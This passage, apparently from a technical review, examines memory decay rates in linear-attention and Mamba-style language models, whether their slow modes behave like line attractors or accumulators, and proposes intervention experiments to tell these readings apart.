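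Yamamoto and colleagues then disabled the recurrent state of one layer at a time and asked the model to repeat a six-digit number from the start of a text. Without layer 17 it never succeeded, even when the text was only 600 tokens long. But disabling layer 0 was just as damaging, and layers 7 and 13 mattered as well. The researchers acknowledge that some of these layers may be necessary for processing any text, so the result is weaker evidence than the comparison with random channels in Falcon Mamba. (That layer 17 stands out in both models is a coincidence of numbering, as the models have different depths.)

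The layers with the slowest memory decay differ between designs. RWKV-4's slowest channels are in its last layers. *GatedFWA* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a model with gated sliding-window attention, where gate values are widely spread in the lower layers and very close to 1 in the deeper ones. In the comparison by Qin and colleagues, however, GLA's later layers had much smaller decay values than HGRN2's.

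### How much comes from initialisation

As in RWKV-4, some of the slow decays may be left over from initialisation. *DAMI* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the decay parameters of a Gated DeltaNet with about 100 million parameters before and after training on 5 billion tokens. The correlation between initial and final values was 0.926 for the heads' trained multipliers and 0.939 for their trained offsets.

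A high correlation means that the heads largely kept their order, so those that were slow after training were mostly the ones that random initialisation had made slow. The decays may still have changed, because the correlation would also be high if training had shifted every head by the same amount.

With the standard initialisation, most heads have short memory and a few have long memory even before training. The multiplier is drawn uniformly between 0 and 16, and the offset is chosen so that the other factor lies between 0.001 and 0.1, distributed uniformly on a logarithmic scale. Ignoring the token's own contribution, the initial time constant is 1 divided by the product of the multiplier and this other factor. Half of all heads therefore start with a time constant below about 16 tokens, 13% start above 100 and only 1.3% above 1,000.

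The one-layer model's gates use the same kind of formula. Its 15 heads have identical designs, but if they started with different random multipliers, some of the spread in their time constants may have existed before training.

### Larger models

Decay rates in small models trained for a short time might not have moved far from their initial values. The best evidence on large models comes from work on making Gated DeltaNet run faster. In *FlashQLA*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far back each head's memory reaches in two versions of Qwen3.8, with 27 billion and 2.4 trillion parameters, because they wanted to skip computations on old tokens that had decayed away.

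Here, a head's decay window is the distance at which the product of its decays falls below e^(−10), or 0.0045%. If the decay is steady, the window is ten time constants long, so a window of 8,000 tokens corresponds to a time constant of about 800 tokens. On texts of 32,000 tokens, 66.9% of the heads in the smaller model and 80.7% in the larger one had windows shorter than 8,000 tokens.

Lin and colleagues emphasise how common short windows are, which matters for saving computation, but the heads with longer windows are more interesting for memory. About a third of the heads in the smaller model and a fifth in the larger one have time constants above roughly 800 tokens. Under the standard initialisation, fewer than 2% of heads would start that high. If Qwen3.8 started from similar values, training must have considerably slowed the decay in many of its heads.

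Each head's window stayed within a characteristic range across 24 texts, but it varied enough that the program recomputes it for every text. The windows reflect only the gate, and the delta rule may erase particular associations much sooner.

### Task and training length

The decays also depend on what the rest of the network can do. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, added small leaky memories to a 125-million-parameter transformer that kept its softmax attention. Some of the units computed a leaky average of a feature over past tokens, and others computed a leaky maximum. All started with decays of about 0.99, a time constant of 100 tokens.

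Training shortened every unit's half-life. The median ended at 1.3 tokens for the averages and 1.5 for the maxima, and no unit kept a decay above 0.97. Several units used this short memory in recognisable ways, such as responding to "rather" and then raising the probability of "than" a token later. Attention could already reach distant tokens, so there was little benefit in the new units storing anything for long. This was a single training run, and access to attention does not always have this effect, since Qwen3.8 also has softmax layers but has slow heads.

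*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports the opposite result for models trained to copy sequences, a task that requires exact long-term storage. Every head of the Gated DeltaNet had a half-life above a billion tokens, which makes it a perfect integrator in practice. In a version of GLA with one decay per head, all heads but one reached half-lives of about 200,000 tokens.

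On the same copying task, models with one decay per row learned half-lives below one token for many of their rows (43.7% in KDA and 30.7% in the corresponding version of GLA). Copying gives no obvious reason to forget anything, and the paper treats these short half-lives as a training failure that left part of the state unused for storage. Setting all the decays to 1 after training made these models less accurate, presumably because the other weights had adapted to the fast-decaying rows.

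Those half-lives far exceed the 4,096 tokens of the copying test, so the length of the text does not cap them. But at the end of a 2,048-token sequence, a head with a time constant of 20,000 tokens retains 90% of its first input, and a perfect integrator retains all of it. Few predictions will depend on this difference, so training on sequences of that length provides little gradient signal to favor either.

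Feng and colleagues tested the choice of timescales directly in models trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. They spread the initial time constants of each layer's six heads over a chosen range and adjusted how strongly each layer's gates respond to tokens. The table gives the average accuracy at finding planted facts in texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

| Initial time constants (tokens) | Accuracy |
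|---|---|
| Standard random values | 30.4% |
| 1 to 1,024, equal ratios | 23.1% |
| 1 to 2,048, equal ratios | 29.1% |
| 1 to 4,096, equal ratios | 44.4% |
| 1 to 4,096, equal steps | 29.0% |

Extending the slowest head to the full training length helped a great deal, but adding more slow heads did not. With equal steps, five of the six heads started above 800 tokens, and accuracy was no better than with random values. The smaller differences may be noise, since individual results fluctuate. For example, one variant found 2.4% of the facts in a set of 4,000-token texts and 9.4% in the corresponding 8,000-token ones.

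The change that raised retrieval by 14 points made language modelling slightly worse, increasing perplexity on Wikipedia text from 44.4 to 45.3. It also did not improve retrieval on six tests with real documents. Predicting the average next token evidently depends very little on the slowest heads, which helps explain why training on ordinary text produces so few of them in small models. Low perplexity is therefore no evidence that a model's slow memory works.

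## Whether the slow modes behave like line attractors

The LSTM that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on reviews had a few slow modes among many fast ones, and the slowest encoded its judgment of the review's sentiment. Some linear-attention models also have a mix of slow and fast heads. The similar decay rates are a reason to compare the two, but they do not show that the slow heads have the same function.

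### The strict definition

Under Ságodi and colleagues' definition, a line attractor needs a line of fixed points and contraction toward that line. Every state of the undecayed sum is a fixed point, so a state pushed in any direction stays where it lands instead of contracting back toward a line.

A constant decay below 1 leaves zero as the only fixed point. *LongMamba* (2025) points out that Mamba's formula always gives a decay factor below 1, so, apart from rounding effects, training cannot make a Mamba layer's state an exact line attractor.

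Neuroscientists do not expect exact lines in the brain either, and Khona and Fiete list tests for real circuits. The states should stay near a low-dimensional set and return to it quickly after a disturbance. The same set should persist across conditions, including after the driving input is removed. In an integrator, equal changes in the external quantity should also move the state by equal distances. Persistence is the most informative of these tests because one-dimensional input can produce one-dimensional states in a circuit with no attractor, as could happen in a head that receives only praise and complaints.

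The table applies these tests to three kinds of head with constant decays.

| Test | No decay | One decay for the whole head | One slow row, the rest fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed points without input | every state | only zero | only zero |
| Drift of a stored value | none | at the head's decay rate | slow |
| Return after a push off the line | none | no faster than the drift | fast |
| Layer itself confines states to few dimensions | no | no | yes |
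| Equal evidence moves the state equally | yes | yes | yes |

The last column comes closest to a line attractor, but even there the slow modes usually don't form a line. The transition matrix acts on each column of the state separately, so one slow row contributes one slow mode per value component, or 64 in RWKV-5. These modes form a line only if everything the layer writes to that row points along a single value direction. In a Gated DeltaNet head with a 128-by-128 state, the gate gives all 16,384 modes the same decay, so the contrast between slow and fast modes exists only between heads. By comparison, the LSTM had about three modes that lasted 100 tokens or more.

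### One slow mode beside a fast one

Suppose a state has one mode with λ = 0.999 and another with λ = 0.8, and both start at 5. After 20 tokens without input they are at 4.90 and 0.06, and after 200 tokens at 4.09 and practically zero. The state first drops almost straight onto the line where the fast mode is zero, then moves slowly along it. Over a 175-word review, the state behaves as it would near a line attractor, except that the slow mode decays by 16%.

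Ságodi and colleagues define precisely what it means to be close to a line attractor. If the drift along a bounded slow manifold never exceeds some speed, some change to the dynamics no larger than that speed turns the manifold into a true continuous attractor. Their theorem is for continuous time, but the discrete linear case is easy to check directly. Replacing a decay factor of 0.999 with 1 changes each step by at most 0.005 as long as the stored value stays between −5 and 5.

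The drift differs from that of many nonlinear networks. When Ságodi and colleagues slightly changed the weights of a small nonlinear line attractor, the line broke up into either one stable fixed point or two with an unstable one between them. With two, the state eventually settles at one of the stable points, so differences in size disappear. A linear slow mode instead shrinks every total by the same proportion. Totals of +2 and +8 keep their signs and their 1-to-4 ratio, though both get smaller relative to whatever the layer writes next. The recurrence cannot restore the lost size, a problem that *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) describes for layers that track probabilities.

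### A tally in a single head

The simplest head that could judge a review gives every word the same key and uses the same vector as the query. If the key has length 1 and each word's value is its valence (+1 for praise, −1 for a complaint, 0 otherwise), the matrix recurrence reduces to

o_t = λ o_(t-1) + v_t

The output is then the leaky tally from the first section. The table shows how much of the first word's contribution remains 175 tokens later, and the final total for the earlier example, a 175-word review with compliments at words 5 and 10 and a complaint at word 170. The table leaves out RetNet's rotation.

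| Decay | First word's share left | Total for the review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +1.00 |
| τ = 1,000 (slowest mode of the sentiment LSTM) | 0.84 | +0.70 |
| τ = 511 (RetNet's slowest experimental head) | 0.71 | +0.45 |
| τ = 322 (slowest head of the one-layer model) | 0.58 | +0.20 |
| τ = 31 (RetNet's fastest experimental head) | 0.004 | −0.84 |
| λ = 0.8 (typical median decay in small models) | about 10⁻¹⁷ | −0.33 |

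The predicted sentiment of this review changes sign at a time constant of about 234 tokens. The slowest heads in small language models therefore retain information long enough to classify a review of ordinary length, but a typical head or row does not.

The example assumes that training gives all opinions the same key and turns their valence into a value. The recurrence doesn't require this, so a study would have to show it. The example also assumes that the order of the evidence doesn't matter. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that if the keys and values are fixed, the undecayed sum is the same in any order. That suits the rows of a data table, where the sum degraded only moderately on long inputs. A DeltaNet trained on at most 1,000 rows degraded much more sharply, which the paper attributes to updates that stay too large late in the sequence.

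### The eigenvalues of a whole stack

For a fixed sequence of input tokens, the eigenvalues of the individual heads determine the eigenvalues of the whole recurrent state, even though a language model has many such layers with nonlinear ones between them.

Take two layers and flatten their matrix states into lists s¹ and s². Their updates are

s¹_t = A¹_t s¹_(t-1) + w¹_t

s²_t = A²_t s²_(t-1) + w²_t

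where w is the flattened product of key and value. In the first layer, A¹_t and w¹_t depend only on the token. In the second, A²_t and w²_t also depend on the first layer's output, and so on s¹_(t-1). They do not depend on s²_(t-1), because a layer computes its keys, values and gates before it reads its own memory. And s² has no effect on the first layer, because outputs only travel upward.

The Jacobian, which holds the response of each new state to small changes in each old one, is therefore

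J = (A¹ 0; C A²)

The block C contains every effect of the first layer's state on the second, including those that pass through nonlinear layers and gates. Because the upper right block is zero, the determinant factorises:

det(J − λI) = det(A¹ − λI) · det(A² − λI)

The eigenvalues of J are the values of λ that make this zero, so they are the eigenvalues of A¹ and A², whatever C contains. Each further layer adds a row of blocks with zeros to the right of its own transition matrix, so the same argument applies to any number of layers. Flattening repeats each layer's eigenvalues once for every column of its state. Many models also store a layer's last few inputs for a short convolution over neighbouring tokens. These stored inputs add only eigenvalues of 0, because each one drops out after a fixed number of tokens.

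Maheswaranathan and colleagues had to search for the LSTM's fixed points and compute a Jacobian at each. In a stack of linear-attention layers, the transition matrices give the same information directly. These matrices also imply that stacking layers cannot produce a mode slower than the slowest one already in a layer. Unlike the eye circuit, a linear-attention stack has no feedback that could lengthen a short time constant, so a long one must come from a gate.

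The same structure allows the model only one resting state for a repeated neutral token, provided every decay stays below some limit less than 1. As the token repeats, the first layer settles into a single state regardless of what it held before. The second layer's input then stops changing, so it settles too, and so on up the stack. Such a model eventually loses its verdict, however slowly, whereas the switch-like network that Marraffa and colleagues analysed had two resting states for the same repeated token, one for "good" and one for "bad".

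The argument does not cover the one-layer model that Wang measured. In that model, the readout from the matrix memory changes the vector that determines the next key, value and decay, so the upper right block is not zero. The time constant of 322 tokens describes a gate and may not describe a mode of the whole network.

### What the eigenvalues miss

If the gates change from token to token, so does J. A product of block-triangular matrices is also block triangular, so the eigenvalues over many tokens are still those of each layer's own product of transition matrices. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) proves the related result that a Mamba block's largest Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which nearby states separate, is never positive. But a Jacobian describes only the effect of small changes. A large change in a lower layer, such as a sign that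 the review has ended, can drop a gate above it from 0.99 to 0.01 and erase the tally there.

Eigenvalues also do not reveal transient growth. Suppose two layers each have one mode with λ = 0.9, and the first passes its value to the second at every token. An input of 1 to the first layer makes the second rise to 3.9 after about ten tokens before it decays. After 50 tokens, the second layer still holds 0.29, while the first holds 0.005. A stack can thus retain an input for longer than expected from its time constants, though not indefinitely.

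*Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) measures total memory by how well the state preserves a signal against noise. In chains of units that work this way, total memory grows with the number of units, while a network with the identity as its transition matrix has a total memory of 1 at any size. For continuous-time networks, *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) uses the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the connection matrix to detect transient growth of the state. For a token-by-token update, the test is whether J has a singular value above 1. In the two-layer example, the largest singular value is 1.53, although both eigenvalues are 0.9.

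Generating text breaks the triangular structure, because each token the model writes depends on the top layer and becomes the next input to the bottom layer. A model that writes "mostly positive so far" can preserve that verdict despite any decay in its recurrent state.

Writing things down does not help with every tally, though. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 language models to count identical items. The median model gave mostly exact counts only up to 50 items, and the best up to 627. Among 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change was zero. Dai and Fan suggest that a note made partway is hard to use because a running count of identical items has no landmark in the text.

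### Slow modes as accumulators

The clearest case of a trained accumulator comes from Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*. They trained Mamba on strings of 0s and 1s in which the probability of each symbol depended on the one before. These probabilities were new in every string, so the model had to estimate them from what it had read. If the current symbol has occurred n times before and symbol j followed it n_j times, the best estimate for j coming next is

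(n_j + β) / (n + 2β)

where β is a constant set by how the probabilities were drawn. With β = 1, if a 0 has led to a 1 three times and to another 0 once, the estimate for a 1 after the next 0 is 4/6, or 67%.

A single Mamba layer learned to match this estimate closely. In a simplified version, training moved the decay close to 1 at every token, so the state kept full counts of all the transitions. The query from the current symbol was nearly orthogonal to the keys of transitions that began with the other symbol, so the layer read only the counts of transitions from the current symbol.

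Bondaschi and colleagues then added a third symbol that appeared 1% of the time and marked a switch to new probabilities. The decay learned by gradient descent went to 0 at that symbol and stayed at 1 everywhere else, the same solution as the gate that reset the tally between two restaurant reviews.

The task favours this result, since the best possible answer is a count. The trained state also does not resemble a line attractor. One decay applies to the whole matrix, so when it is near 1 every direction is slow and nothing contracts, as in the undecayed sum. The approach also scales badly, because no language model can keep a separate count for every phrase. Bondaschi and colleagues prove that if the next symbol depends on the last k symbols, the state of any recurrent model that closely matches the best estimate must grow roughly as 2ᵏ.

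### Slow modes as storage for facts

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, argue for a lookup memory. Their models read a list of key-value pairs and then had to return the value for each key shown. The researchers reduced Mamba to a short convolution followed by linear attention with the identity as its transition matrix. Recall failed completely without the convolution, which joins each token to the one before it so that a value can enter the state together with its key.

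The trained weights matched the predicted circuit almost exactly. The state itself looked random, but when Koren and colleagues projected it back onto the vocabulary, it became a table with large entries at the stored pairs. They compare it to a hash table, a standard data structure that stores items at positions computed from their keys. For one query, the probability of correct recall is approximately

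Φ(√(ND/(F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

where F is the number of facts, V the vocabulary size, and N and D the sizes of the compressed keys and values. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With 16 facts and a vocabulary of 1,024, the formula gives 19% for N = D = 16, 81% for 32 and over 99.9% for 64. It has no term for the age of a fact, because nothing decays. On this reading, a slow head is useful because it spares old facts a second source of loss on top of interference.

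The theory covers only the simplified linear model, though full Mamba layers followed a similar curve once the researchers adjusted a constant. In pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, recall also fell as the number of facts rose, and the model with the largest state retained the most. This account also fits the Falcon Mamba experiment, in which blocking long-memory channels removed the first statement in a list.

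These results do not rule out accumulation. Each key in the list of facts occurs only once, so no total can build up under it. In the strings of 0s and 1s, the same few transitions recur, so the same kind of sum becomes a set of counters. Whether a linear-attention state accumulates counts or stores separate entries therefore depends partly on how often its keys repeat.

The head's output also depends on the query. Suppose a head stores opinions about food under the key (1, 0) and opinions about service under (0, 1). After two compliments about the food and one complaint about the service, the state is (2, −1). The query (1, 0) returns the food balance, 2, and the query (0, 1) returns the service balance, −1. The query (1, 1) returns the overall balance, +1. The slow directions here form a plane, and the overall balance is one of the quantities that can be read from it.

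Ordinary text probably falls between the two tasks. The low rank of many trained states is consistent with repeated writes under a few keys, but equally consistent with a few associations being much stronger than the rest.

### Attraction to the first token

In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) prove that under certain conditions every token's vector converges exponentially to the direction of the first token's vector or to its opposite. They also find that Falcon Mamba concentrates more on the first token in deeper layers. The results seem at first to be direct evidence of attractors in these models.

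However, the time variable in their equations is depth. They treat a stack of layers as a continuous process in which all the tokens of a text move together from one layer to the next. Decay from token to token appears only in the coefficients for how strongly earlier tokens influence later ones. The theorem therefore describes what happens to a token's vector as it passes through more and more layers, not how long a head's state lasts as the model processes more tokens.

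The limit would not be a line attractor even along the depth axis, because each token ends at one of two opposite points and there is no continuous range of resting positions that could store a graded value. The main convergence proof also relies on all channels sharing the same decay and all layers sharing the same parameters, assumptions that real models do not satisfy.

### Slow modes as a design choice

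A sceptic could reply that slow modes exist mostly because designers put them there. Sun and colleagues fixed RetNet's decays by hand, and in a small Gated DeltaNet the heads largely kept the order that random initialisation gave them. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) adds a second, slow state to each layer, which accumulates a weighted history of the fast one. Finding a slow mode in that model would not show whether training produces slow modes on its own.

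*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) gives this view some support. The paper examines heads in Mamba-2 selected because their timestep rises sharply at the start of a text. The timestep sets both the decay and the strength of writing. Removing the input-dependent part of the timestep in these heads, or otherwise altering it, raised the loss by at most 0.16 (about 17% in perplexity), while suppressing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3. The model evidently depends much more on these heads' output than on the fine control of their timestep. However, Jiang and Zhang did not choose the heads for being slow, so the result may not carry over to heads with the longest memory.

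The sceptical view explains where many slow modes come from better than it explains what they do. A network can learn to store its verdict in a slow mode even if the decay was set by hand, and Falcon Mamba's long-memory channels are clearly useful for recall. Design also doesn't fully explain where slow modes come from, since training moved the decay close to 1 in the counting task, and Qwen3.8 has far more slow heads than standard initialisation would produce.

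### An experiment that would decide

There seems to be no published fixed-point or intervention study of evidence integration in linear attention or Mamba. Two related causal studies do not follow a running total. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) corrupts a key in a recall task and restores internal activations to see which ones bring back the answer. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) finds that only a small fraction of Mamba's activation subspaces have large causal effects.

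The small artificial language of Maheswaranathan and Sussillo would be a good starting point, because the correct total is known at every word. A small Gated DeltaNet trained on this language could use a slow head to track the total and fast heads in lower layers to track recent modifiers. If so, removing the fast heads should disrupt negation but leave the model able to add up plain words, as removing the modifier directions did in the GRU.

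Researchers could then run the same test on a pretrained model reading restaurant reviews. The model should have no softmax attention layers, or the researchers should block those layers from attending to the review, since otherwise the model could recount the words at the end. After each review, the model would answer one question about the overall verdict and others about details such as the food or the service.

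The main intervention would add evidence directly to the memory. The researchers would run a review with and without one extra compliment about the food, and record the resulting difference in the slow heads' states. They would then add that difference to the same heads halfway through other reviews and let the model process the rest of the text. A second intervention would shorten the slow heads' time constants, and a third would swap their states between reviews. The three readings predict different results for these interventions.

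| Intervention on the slow heads | Accumulator | Memory for facts | Little role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the effect of one compliment about the food | Verdict improves by about the same amount in every review | Mainly answers about the food change | No more effect than in other heads |
| Shorten τ from 322 to 31 tokens | Early opinions lose weight in the verdict | Early details disappear | Little change |
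| Swap states between reviews with equal totals but different details | Verdict and details stay the same | Details swap | Little change |

The second intervention tests a numerical prediction. If the verdict comes from a leaky total, each word's influence should match the product of the decays after it. Shortening the time constant would then leave the first word of a 175-word review with 0.4% of its original influence, rather than 58%. A memory for facts would also lose early material, but its effect on the verdict need not follow that product.

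The size of the added evidence should vary too. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) simulates a line attractor alongside a system with two resting states. A push of any size leaves a lasting displacement on the line, but in the other system only a push past the midpoint has a lasting effect. A linear-attention stack that keeps reading the same token can't be such a two-state system by itself, but the gates in its upper layers could still make it act like one over the length of a review.

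Dai and Fan could read the running count from the activations of six open models, but changing the count along the readable direction at the final token left the answer the same at almost every site they tried. Transplanting the complete internal states of the last few items did carry the count over. This is a reason to use the actual difference between two runs instead of a direction found by a probe, which may not affect the answer even if the count can be read from it.

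Jiang and Zhang found that removing their selected heads from Mamba-2 cut the number of planted facts it retrieved from 30 out of 30 to none. Yet a second set of heads, which had only 13 of 254 in common with the first, had at least as large an effect on predictions just after the start of a text. Damage from removing the slow heads would therefore not show that the tally is stored only there. The controls should include an equal number of faster heads from the same layers, with outputs of similar size, and these should receive the same three interventions.
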